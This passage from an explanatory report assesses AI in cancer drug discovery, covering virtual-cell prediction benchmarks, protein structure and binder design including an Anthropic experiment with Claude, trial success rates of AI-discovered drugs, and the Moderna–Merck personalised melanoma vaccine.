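All seven models had a clearly larger error than the addition. The error was the L2 distance between predicted and observed activity, on a logarithmic scale, for the 1,000 most active genes. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Adding up the effects of single genes cannot predict surprises, such as two genes that do little separately and a lot together. These surprises matter for drug combinations, but none of the deep learning models were better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. In a further test on genes not altered in the training data, no deep learning model consistently beat the average response to altering the other genes. The best method was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell line, so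 data on altered cells seem to help more than a huge collection of data on unaltered ones.

Other groups reported similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, reported a simple baseline that beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that plain averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets.

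The main reply is that a metric focused on the effects specific to each gene might favour the deep models. Most genes barely react when one gene is changed, and many changes set off the same general response, so a method that always predicts the average gets a small error without using any information about the changed gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did try other metrics, including the error on the genes that reacted most, and got the same overall result. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some metrics, and describes the question as open.

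*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three simple baselines, on many measures. On cells from new donors, the changes predicted by all nine had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. Yet the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most included only about 35% of the true top 50. For new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but the責 predicted response was less than 30% as large as the real one. In a combined ranking for new cell lines and donors, two deep models came first and second, and a linear model came third. The models are weakest at identifying the genes that change, which is what someone looking for a drug target mostly needs to know.

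A public competition produced similar results. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that the models did not yet consistently outperform simple methods. A model first described in 1970 led the rankings for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

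The 2026 challenge was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no examples of altered cells. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a median score of 0.071 in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. Their own entry, which AI agents developed over a month with some human steering, cost about $7,700 and ranked in the top 8.4%. Its score of 0.234 is real progress over predicting the average, but still far from good enough to replace the experiment.

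Simple methods also remain competitive. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that beat GEARS and two newer deep-learning models on unseen cell lines.

### A drug combination that a model proposed

A model that is unreliable on average can still produce a good idea, provided someone tests it. In October 2025, Google and Yale University released Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B (C2S-Scale). *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes it as a model of the "language" of individual cells. C2S-Scale represents a cell as a list of gene names, ordered by how active each gene is, so that a language model can process the list like a sentence.

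The researchers used the model on a known problem in immunotherapy. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells inspect these fragments for signs of cancer. The immune system overlooks some tumours because they display too few fragments. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases antigen presentation. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, according to AI Spectrum India, a technology news site, and predicted that one, silmitasertib, would increase antigen presentation only where a little interferon was already present.

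Laboratory tests supported the prediction. DHInsights' *Google's new AI model points the way to making hidden tumors visible* (2025) reports that silmitasertib with a low dose of interferon raised antigen presentation by about 50%. eWeek's *Google's Gemma Model Helps Uncover Promising Cancer Therapy Pathway* quotes Google as saying it had confirmed the idea "with experimental validation in living cells". This is accurate, but the cells were in a laboratory, not in a patient.

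The result is a sensible starting point for research. The prediction was specific and could have failed, and silmitasertib is an existing drug, so a trial could begin sooner than with a new molecule. Tests in animals with a working immune system are needed to find out whether immune cells would attack tumours that display 50% more fragments. One success is also little evidence of how often the model is right. Estimating that would require knowing how many of its other predictions were tested and how many of those failed.

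### Predicting the shape of a protein

Once researchers have a target protein, they want to know its shape, because a drug usually has to fit into a pocket in the protein or onto its surface. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts it in minutes from the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined, and it compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

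DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese overview of medical AI, reports that AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein shapes. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, has released a newer model, ESMFold2. Its atlas holds 1.1 billion predicted shapes, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

Drug designers often need to know more than a protein's shape, so AlphaFold 3 and similar systems predict the protein together with the molecule attached to it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) cites an independent test on structures published after the models were trained. Accuracy depended strongly on how closely a case resembled the training data, and the models largely reproduced arrangements found in that data. This is a serious weakness in the search for new kinds of drugs. A European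 project called LIGAND-AI is trying to reduce it with laboratory measurements of binding for many more proteins and molecules (EMBL, *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*, 2026).

Proteins also change shape, so a single predicted structure can miss a pocket where a drug could bind. KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers of the lung, bowel and pancreas, was long considered impossible to target with drugs because it seemed to have no usable pocket. Chemists then found a molecule that attached to KRAS and revealed a pocket absent from its usual shape. Approved drugs now bind in that pocket. Stańczak and Niazi examined four difficult cancer targets, including KRAS, and found that laboratory work and older computational methods were decisive for all four. Generative AI, software that designs new molecules, had not yet contributed to any approved or clinically successful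 drug against them.

### Generating and ranking molecules

Designers used to search large collections of existing molecules. Generative models can instead propose molecules that nobody has made. For proteins, the usual method is diffusion. During training, the model is given real protein structures with increasing amounts of random noise added, and learns to remove it. To design a new protein, it starts from pure noise next to the target and removes the noise step by step until it has a backbone that fits. A second model chooses an amino acid sequence that should fold into that backbone. A third predicts the shape of the new protein and the target together, and gives a confidence score that designers use to rank the candidates.

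This has cut the number of candidates a laboratory must make. Early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few that bound (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*), while recent ones need tens or hundreds. *Latent-X* (2025) reports strong binders after testing only 30 to 100 designs per target. The company Manifold Bio measured a million designs from one generative model and found binders for 68% of 127 targets, but none for the other 32%.

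### Anthropic's protein-design experiment

Binders are small proteins meant to attach to one target protein. To design one, someone still has to choose where on the target it should attach, install the programs, decide how to combine them and pick the designs to order. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested whether Claude could do this work.

Researchers chose 16 targets and gave Claude a written protocol of about 16,000 words, a third of it scientific guidance and the rest on managing the work. The protocol set criteria for scoring and ranking protein designs, but Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind and which designs to submit. Two versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, used publicly available design programs in runs of 24 to 48 hours and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience,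 then made the proteins and tested whether they bound.

One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. For the other 15, the laboratories tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27%) bound. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Of the designs it had ranked first, 49% bound.

For six targets, Adaptyv Bio had already held open competitions, which give some idea of what human designers achieve. Shanehsazzadeh compares the results:

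| Target | What it is | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | Receptor on immune cells | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | Part of the cell's system for destroying proteins | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | Inactive form of a protein that limits muscle growth | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah G | Surface protein of the Nipah virus | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
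| EGFR | Growth receptor that drives some cancers | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | Enzyme | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude did clearly better on the first four. On the last two, including the cancer target EGFR, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison is also not a fair one, because the competitions had different rules and budgets and attracted beginners as well as experts, and Claude's reading list included results from four of them. Anthropic did not have human experts run a matching project, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that Claude's designs are better than an expert's would be. The experiment does show that a language model can run such a project almost unaided.

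Laboratory tests remain necessary because designs can fail. None of 90 designs bound to MBP, a bacterial protein, and only 3 of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein. Claude's confidence scores did little to predict these failures. Designs for these two targets and for 15-PGDH had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70. Designs for VEGF-A, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels, had a median of 0.72, and 54 of 90 bound.

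A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, has since reached a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Its best binders for EGFR were ten times as strong as the best competition entries. The two hit rates are not directly comparable because the targets differed, but the trend is clearly upward.

### Why a binder is not a drug

The 2026 perspective *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, published in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery by a group led by Andreas Bender, argues that the field tends to confuse finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, with finding a drug. Shaywitz, a co-author, notes that public databases list more than a million ligands with some biological activity, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat, because chemists made many of those ligands as research tools, not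 as potential medicines. But a ligand still lacks many of the properties a drug needs.

Claude's most striking success was its binders for RBX1. When the laboratory measured the best one side by side with the competition winner, it had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar, against 45 for the winner. (The constant is the concentration at which half the target molecules are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding.) But RBX1 sits inside cells, and proteins generally cannot cross the cell membrane by themselves. A patient's kidneys would also quickly remove such a small protein from the blood, and the immune system might attack it. Even if it reached RBX1, it might attach without changing what RBX1 does. Nobody tested any of the 354 binders for an effect on its target, which Shanehsazzadeh names as the study's chief limitation.

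Designed binders can also be hard to test in animals. PD-L1 is a protein that tumours use to hold off immune cells, and several approved cancer drugs block it. The laboratory also tested 36 PD-L1 binders on the mouse version of the protein, and only two attached, both weakly. The other 34 would be of little use in ordinary mice, so researchers would need specially bred animals or new designs.

Adaptyv writes that the proteins "are not real therapeutics" and lists the steps still needed: a stable form that a factory can produce, an effect in living cells, then tests in more realistic tissue and in animals. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) also calls a strong binder just the first step and notes that small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug.

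Toxicity is one of the hardest requirements to predict. Models learn from past measurements which chemical structures tend to damage the liver or disturb the heartbeat. They can screen thousands of candidates before anyone makes them, which saves chemists from working on molecules with known faults. The models are less good at predicting harm that depends on the dose, the patient's other illnesses or what the liver turns the drug into. Some side effects come from acting on the target itself. Drugs that block EGFR often cause a rash because skin cells need EGFR too, and a better-designed molecule for the same target will not necessarily avoid that. In their review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Mao and Yan (2026) attribute about 30% of Phase II failures to safety problems and 50% to 60% to drugs that did not work.

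Chemical models can also take shortcuts, much as image models do with pen marks. The perspective's supplement describes an analysis of what makes compounds bitter that picked out fragments of sugar rings. The pattern appeared in the data because many natural compounds are bitter and many carry sugars, but it does not explain the bitterness. A chemist would notice this coincidence at once, but a similar one in data on liver damage could be much harder to spot.

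### How much time and money discovery can save

People who work on these tools answer that the early steps are slow and expensive, and that speeding them up is worthwhile even if other steps remain. Anthropic says that designing a binder has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target, and that 10% to 15% of designs typically bind. Adaptyv estimates that designing and testing binders that distinguish two variants of a receptor would have taken a laboratory a year not long ago, and now takes a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars. That cost looks optimistic, because Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing for a single target, or about $3,600 per target when Claude worked on 14 at once, before any laboratory costs. Even so, this is cheap by the standards of drug development.

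AI can also save time on routine laboratory work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what they have made. The model produced finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, and they matched the laboratory's own. A chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but most of that time was spent waiting.

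The best-known figure for a complete project comes from a drug for lung fibrosis, not cancer. Mao and Yan report that discovery took 18 months with AI, compared with the usual four to five years. This is a single case, and companies have little reason to publicise slow projects, but AI could plausibly shorten discovery by two or three years.

The perspective does not dispute that ligands are now found faster, but argues that the speed-up is at the wrong stage of drug development. In its model of equal improvements at different stages, raising the success rate of trials, especially around Phase II, helped most. Most AI work concentrates on earlier steps, where data are plentiful and a laboratory can check an answer within days.

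Szalay, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also considers reducing failures the top priority for most of the process. Szalay estimates that cutting the failure rate at every step by 20%, for instance from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. Based on the failure rates that Sertkaya and colleagues give for cancer drugs, a 20% cut in laboratory and animal tests alone would raise the share of candidates eventually approved from 4.1% to about 4.5%. The same cut in Phase II alone would raise it to 6.3%, and a 20% cut at every stage would raise it to about 10%.

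So far there is no good evidence that AI has lowered these failure rates. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, lists many AI-assisted drugs in trials but cautions against reading the list as a sign of better success rates. A large share of these drugs are for cancer, which the review attributes mainly to the abundance of data on kinases, enzymes that many existing cancer drugs block.

Better design tools should help prevent Phase II failures in which the drug binds too weakly or too little of it reaches the tumour, because researchers can generate and test more candidates. They will not help if the target matters too little to the disease, since even a drug that binds to it perfectly will fail. Tools for choosing targets, including virtual cells, could prevent those failures, but they have improved much less than tools for designing molecules.

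## How AI-designed drugs and vaccines have fared in patients

If software has improved more at designing molecules than at choosing targets, AI-designed drugs should do better than others in Phase I, where the molecule matters most, but not in Phase II, where the target matters most. The results so far fit that pattern, but they are few and depend on which drugs one counts.

### What counts as AI-discovered

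No regulator defines "AI-discovered". The FDA's approval records and the US clinical trial register don't show whether a company used AI. In the narrowest sense, software proposes both the target and the molecule. In looser senses, it may only have predicted the target's shape or searched a collection of molecules that chemists then improved by hand. Scientific Computing World quotes the computational scientist Peter Coveney calling the question of what AI has discovered "a debatable issue in its own right".

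Whether an AI-discovered drug is already on the market depends on the definition. Baricitinib was an approved arthritis drug when BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to identify it as a treatment for COVID-19, a use regulators later approved. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, lists it among AI's notable achievements. But baricitinib doesn't count if the molecule has to be new. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, identified no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of the end of July 2026.

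Counts of drugs in trials vary for the same reason. The survey cites one count of 117, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, and another of more than 173. The survey itself includes a drug if the company credits AI with much of the work on the target or the molecule. This rule is practical, but a company trying to raise money has a reason to credit AI.

### Success rates in Phase I and Phase II

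In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the first analysis of success rates. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Their broad definition covered vaccines, old drugs with new uses and any compound aimed at a target that AI had found, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. About half of the studies were in cancer.

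By the end of 2023, only 24 of the compounds had Phase I results and 10 had Phase II results. The confidence intervals below treat the drugs' outcomes as independent. The historical rates come from Singhera and colleagues and are for drugs in general.

| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
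| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

Luck alone probably does not explain the Phase I result, since even the bottom of the interval is above the historical range. The Phase II result is almost uninformative, because the true rate could be anywhere from less than a third of the historical rate to nearly twice as high. Cancer drugs fail Phase II more often than others (only 27% passed in the 2000–2018 figures), so four successes in ten would be a good result for cancer drugs but an ordinary one for a mix of cancer and other drugs.

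Stańczak and Niazi take the two rates to mean that AI produces molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet reduce uncertainty about whether a target matters in the disease. Singhera and colleagues report an objection from Bender's group that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety and dosing are less likely. On this view, the companies passed Phase I because they chose easier projects.

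The objection has some support. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier study of 24 AI companies by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that more than 60% of the disclosed targets were enzymes such as kinases, a class that drug makers know well. But the companies had disclosed detailed target information for only about a quarter of their programmes. A fair test would compare AI-designed drugs with ordinary drugs for the same or similar targets, which the 2024 tally did not do. If the targets were familiar, that should have raised the Phase II success rate too, so an average result there looks slightly worse.

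A better Phase I rate, if it is real, could raise the share of drugs that pass all three phases. Suppose that 50% of drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and 60% of those pass Phase III. Then 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 12% pass all three. If 85% pass Phase I and the later rates stay the same, the share is 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 20%.

That would be a large but expensive gain, because 85 of every 100 drugs would need a Phase II trial instead of 50, and each would still have only a 24% chance of passing the remaining phases. Raising the Phase II rate by the same proportion, from 40% to 68%, would also bring the overall success rate to 20%, with no additional Phase II trials. The calculation also assumes that the additional drugs that pass Phase I are as likely to work as the others. For cancer, the gain would be smaller. Based on the 2000–2018 figures, raising the Phase I rate from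 61% to 85% would increase the share of drugs eventually approved from 6% to a little over 8%.

Newer tallies still don't show whether AI-designed drugs do better in late-stage trials. Of the 117 drugs in the 2026 count, 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II, but a drug can complete a trial and still fail it. The older tally listed 10 drugs with Phase II results, more than the 8 in the newer count, probably because the definitions differ. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, reviewed studies and company reports up to February 2026 and found faster early research but no clear improvement in late-stage success. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the 2024 analysis for the Boston Consulting Group, is more hopeful about Phases II and III because many companies are now investing in choosing targets. Most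 drugs from that work have not reached Phase II yet, so the older results don't rule out an improvement.

### Cancer drugs from AI companies

In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner began a human trial of what is usually called the first AI-designed drug. The drug, DSP-1181, was for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and its early research took less than 12 months, compared with an average of about four and a half years. Development ended after Phase I, although Niazi describes the safety profile as favourable. In October 2023, Exscientia also stopped developing EXS21546, a cancer drug meant to stop tumours from suppressing nearby immune cells. The company doubted that it could find a dose that was both effective and safe.

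Recursion, an American company that uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, bought Exscientia in November 2024. Six months later it dropped three drugs that were already in trials. One of them, REC-994, was for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, but longer follow-up did not confirm the trend.

The table shows where the main cancer programmes in the IntuitionLabs survey stood at the end of July 2026. A response means a tumour shrank by a set amount.

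| Drug and company | Target | Cancer | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zovegalisib (Relay) | PI3Kα | Breast | Median of 11.0 months before the cancer progressed |
| IAM1363 (Iambic) | HER2 | Tumours with altered HER2 | Partial responses in 28% of patients |
| SGR-1505 (Schrödinger) | MALT1 | B-cell lymphoma | Responses in 22% of patients |
| REC-617 (Recursion) | CDK7 | Advanced solid tumours | One confirmed partial response, in ovarian cancer |
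| REC-1245 (Recursion) | RBM39 | Solid tumours and lymphoma | In Phase I/II |
| ISM6331 (Insilico) | TEAD | Mesothelioma | In Phase I |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | CDC7 | Acute leukaemia | Stopped in August 2025 after two deaths |

These early results have no comparison group. A 28% response rate is encouraging in people whose cancer has already resisted several drugs, as was true of many of Iambic's patients, but it is a surrogate endpoint. None of the drugs in the table had yet beaten another treatment in a randomised trial.

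Zovegalisib is the furthest along. Many breast cancers carry a mutation in PI3Kα, an enzyme that promotes growth. Older drugs against it also block the normal enzyme in healthy tissue, which raises blood sugar and limits the dose. Relay simulated how the protein moves and used the results to design a molecule that mainly blocks the mutant form. Patients who took it went a median of 11 months before their cancer progressed. That compares well with past trials of similar drugs, but such comparisons are unreliable because the patients differ. In 2025, Relay began a Phase III trial comparing zovegalisib with an approved drug. Success would be good evidence that computational design works, but not that AI can find new targets, since researchers have known about PI3Kα for decades.

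The Phase I record is not uniformly good. In Schrödinger's trial of SGR-2921, which raised the dose step by step in patients with advanced disease, the company judged that the treatment had contributed to two deaths. Schrödinger designs molecules largely by simulating the physics of how they bind to proteins, and uses machine learning to extend those calculations to many more molecules, so some people would not call its drugs AI-discovered. Excluding them would remove this failure from the record, but it would also remove SGR-1505, which has shrunk tumours.

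Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, designed ISM6331 for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining often caused by asbestos. On 29 July 2026 the FDA gave the drug Fast Track status, which gives the company closer contact with the agency and possibly a quicker review. The status does not mean the FDA has found that the drug works, though companies announce it as a milestone. Insilico had scheduled the first results in patients for a cancer congress in October.

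Recursion's REC-4881 is meant to prevent cancer in people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition. They grow hundreds of polyps in the bowel and almost always develop cancer unless doctors remove the bowel. In a Phase II trial, the drug cut the amount of polyp tissue by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. It will take years to learn whether that delays surgery or prevents cancer. Recursion licensed the molecule from another drug maker and used its own software to find the new use, so this drug too is AI-discovered only under a broad definition.

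Isomorphic Labs is the best-known and best-funded company designing drugs with AI, but it has not yet produced any evidence from patients. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, founded it in 2021 to design drugs with the technology behind AlphaFold, and it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected AI-designed drugs to be in trials by the end of 2025, then in January 2026 moved the date to the end of 2026. At the end of July, the company had not named a drug candidate. A one-year delay is common in drug development and does not mean the molecules are bad.

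### Rentosertib, a drug for lung fibrosis

The closest thing to a complete test of AI drug discovery has been in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, not cancer. The disease scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and existing drugs only slow it. Insilico's software proposed TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, as a target, and then generated a molecule to block it, rentosertib. The drug therefore meets even the narrowest definition of AI-discovered, and it has been tested against a placebo in a randomised trial.

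The Phase IIa trial involved 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Benefits increased with the dose, as one would expect from a drug that works.

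The result is promising but uncertain. The researchers divided the patients among placebo and three dosing schedules, with about 18 in each group, and the margins of error for the two averages overlap. The trial was mainly meant to test safety. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years, and breathing capacity is a surrogate for survival. According to the published paper, in a passage IntuitionLabs quotes, AI-discovered drugs had failed Phase II about as often as others.

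In July 2026, Insilico registered a Phase III trial of about 320 patients, with 52 weeks of treatment, and expected it to start at the end of August. Even if the trial enrols everyone within a year, the last patients will not finish until about August 2028. One other AI-engineered drug has already reached Phase III, an antibody for severe asthma from the company Generate:Biomedicines. It acts on TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks, so success would be evidence that AI can improve a molecule, but not that it can find targets.

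### The melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck

The strongest result in cancer comes from Moderna and Merck, which the 2024 tally did not cover because neither began as an AI company. They make intismeran autogene, a vaccine for people who already have cancer. Doctors give it after surgery to help the immune system destroy any remaining melanoma cells.

Each patient receives a different vaccine. A laboratory sequences DNA from the tumour and from healthy blood cells, and a computer compares the two to find the tumour's mutations. Some mutations change a protein, and cancer cells may then display fragments of the changed protein, called neoantigens. Healthy cells do not have these fragments, so immune cells called T cells can recognise them as foreign.

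An algorithm then selects up to 34 mutations, according to Moderna's *Exploring One Medicine for One Patient*. The factory makes a strand of mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for building proteins, and packs it in tiny droplets of fat. The strand encodes protein fragments containing the selected mutations. After injection, the patient's cells make these fragments and display them to T cells.

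Choosing the mutations is difficult because a melanoma can have hundreds, and most are useless as vaccine targets. The tumour must be using the mutated gene, and its cells must cut up the protein while leaving the changed fragment intact. The fragment must then fit into one of the patient's HLA proteins, which hold fragments on the cell surface and vary from person to person. Finally, the patient must have T cells that can recognise the fragment and HLA protein together. AMJ's *AI Improves mRNA Vaccine Design in Cancer* reports that only a small proportion of the fragments that conventional software predicts will bind provoke an immune response.

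Machine learning models can combine these factors and learn how much weight to give each. In 2023 researchers at Ludwig Cancer Research trained models on laboratory tests from 131 patients and improved the ranking of neoantigens by 30%. They measured this improvement on a benchmark, not in patients. Moderna and Merck have not published their algorithm in full.

The first trial in people began in 2017. In one part, 16 patients received the vaccine after surgery for melanoma or lung cancer, and it strengthened existing immune responses and produced new ones, according to Mass General (2024). A Phase IIb trial followed, with 157 patients whose melanoma had spread to lymph nodes or beyond before surgeons removed it. All received pembrolizumab (Keytruda), an antibody that keeps tumours from switching off T cells. Researchers randomly assigned 107 of them to receive the vaccine as well.

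The table compares this trial's five-year results with those of the later Phase III trial. The five-year results come from *Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Versus Pembrolizumab Alone in High-Risk Resected Melanoma* (2026), and the Phase III figures come from Steinzor's *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (2026). The ratios compare the vaccine plus pembrolizumab with pembrolizumab alone.

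| | Phase IIb | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 157 | 1,137 |
| Typical follow-up | 60.3 months | 24.6 months |
| Hazard ratio for recurrence or death | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.89) | 0.58 (0.45 to 0.75) |
| Hazard ratio for distant spread or death | 0.41 (0.20 to 0.84) | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85) |
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.47 (0.17 to 1.35) | Too early to report |

The smaller trial could not show whether the combination helps patients live longer. BioSpace reported that it "boosted overall survival by 53%", but the data are compatible with effects ranging from an 83% lower death rate to a 35% higher one. Patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and this can influence how they behave and how doctors judge unclear scans.

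The Phase III trial was much stronger because the comparison group received placebo injections, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had the vaccine. It also admitted people with earlier-stage melanomas, starting at stage IIB. On 19 August 2026 the companies announced that the trial had met its main goal at a planned early analysis, and released detailed results on 22 October.

After two years, 82.2% of patients who got the vaccine were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those who didn't. The vaccine therefore spared about one patient in eight a recurrence or death in that time. Preventing a recurrence of melanoma is a clinical benefit, since a recurrence usually means more surgery or drugs and a real risk of dying. It is still unknown whether the vaccine also extends life, because some patients who relapse respond well to further treatment. Serious side effects attributed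 to treatment were about equally common in both groups (14.2% and 13.4%), though half of the vaccinated patients had a fever.

The benefit appeared only after the first six months. Until then the two groups did equally well (a hazard ratio of 0.99), and afterwards the ratio fell to 0.42, a 58% reduction. A delay makes sense, because patients receive nine doses three weeks apart and T cells need time to multiply. Merck (2026) put the 58% near the top of its announcement, next to the 42% reduction for the whole trial. The 58% comes from an analysis planned in advance, but it leaves out everyone who had already relapsed, so the groups it compares are no longer exactly those that were randomly assigned. The 42% is the better guide for a patient deciding whether to have the vaccine, because it includes the first six months.

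Marco Gerlinger, an oncologist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, said in August that the trial "provides proof of principle that personalised cancer vaccines work" (*Personalised cancer vaccine slows melanoma recurrence, suggest topline phase III results*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026). But Moderna's shares fell 21% after the October release. Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, wrote that the vaccine had met high expectations and quoted an analyst who attributed the fall to investors selling on the news. Steinzor cites a different reason, that some investors had hoped for a ratio closer to the smaller trial's 0.51.

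Two of the analysts' doubts also matter for patients. One bank, RBC, pointed out that giving immunotherapy before surgery may work about as well as the vaccine and cost less. The Phase III trial does not test this, because nobody in it had drug treatment before surgery. Another bank, BMO, warned against assuming that the vaccine will work in other cancers. Sunlight causes many mutations in melanoma, which gives the algorithm plenty to choose from, and melanoma also responds unusually well to immunotherapy. Many pancreatic and prostate tumours have far fewer mutations. Merck and Moderna have nine trials under way in several cancers, including three Phase III trials in lung cancer, which will provide better evidence of whether the vaccine works beyond melanoma.

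### How much credit the algorithm deserves

One could call the vaccine the first AI-designed cancer treatment to succeed in Phase III. An algorithm chose its contents separately for every patient, which no team of chemists could have done by hand at that scale. But the trial compared the vaccine with a placebo, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the whole product rather than the algorithm alone. That product includes the mRNA, the fat droplets that protect it, the sequencing and any general immune stimulation from the injections. Lennard Lee, who advises England's health service on cancer vaccines, stresses the enormous investment in mRNA technology and manufacturing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

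To measure how much the algorithm contributes to the vaccine's effect, researchers would need a third group of patients whose vaccines were identical except that the mutations were chosen at random or by a simple rule, such as taking those in the most active genes. No trial of intismeran has had such a group.

A made-up example shows how much the algorithm's contribution can vary. Suppose a tumour has 300 mutations, of which 15 could provoke a useful immune response, and a vaccine has room for 34. A random choice would include fewer than two of the useful ones on average (34 × 15 / 300 = 1.7), while an algorithm five times as good as chance would include eight or nine. The algorithm adds little if two are enough for T cells to control the remaining cancer, but nearly all of the benefit depends on it if six are needed. In a tumour with only 30 mutations, the vaccine can include them all, so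 ranking them makes no difference.

In the Phase IIb trial, vaccinated patients developed new families of T cells, and these grew more in patients who stayed free of cancer than in those who relapsed. This suggests that the vaccine works as its makers intended, although people with healthier immune systems might have both stronger responses and fewer relapses. The immune measurements also do not show that a simpler selection method would have done worse.

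A vaccine's benefit can't always be divided into a percentage due to AI and a percentage due to everything else. If the vaccine needs both the mRNA and a good selection of targets to work, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so it makes no sense to say that AI contributed 30% or 70%. It is more useful to ask how much worse patients would do with the best selection method that does not use machine learning.

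The companies have little reason to pay for that comparison, and patients might reasonably refuse a vaccine that researchers expect to be inferior. But regulators will face a similar question when they decide what evidence a new version of Moderna's algorithm needs. BioSpace's *AI Enables Individualized Cancer Vaccines* reports that Moderna "locked down" the algorithm before the clinical studies began so that the treatment would not change during them. The trial results therefore apply to that version, but Moderna hopes the algorithm will improve by learning from patients' results.

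A small study could provide some of this evidence without giving anyone a vaccine made only by the weaker method. Researchers could use one method to choose half the mutations in each patient's vaccine and another method to choose the rest, then test the patient's blood to see which ones the T cells recognise. A few dozen patients might be enough to tell which method's choices are better, since each patient would serve as their own comparison. Finding out whether the better choices prevent more relapses would still take a trial about as large as the one Moderna and Merck have just run, and probably larger, because two working vaccines are likely to differ less from each other than a vaccine does from a placebo.

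## Could AI end most cancers within ten years?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors that cancer and several other diseases would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). On that timeline, AI would have to end most cancers in about the time that one melanoma vaccine, from Moderna and Merck, took to go from its first trial in people (2017) to its Phase III results (2026).

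### The argument in five premises

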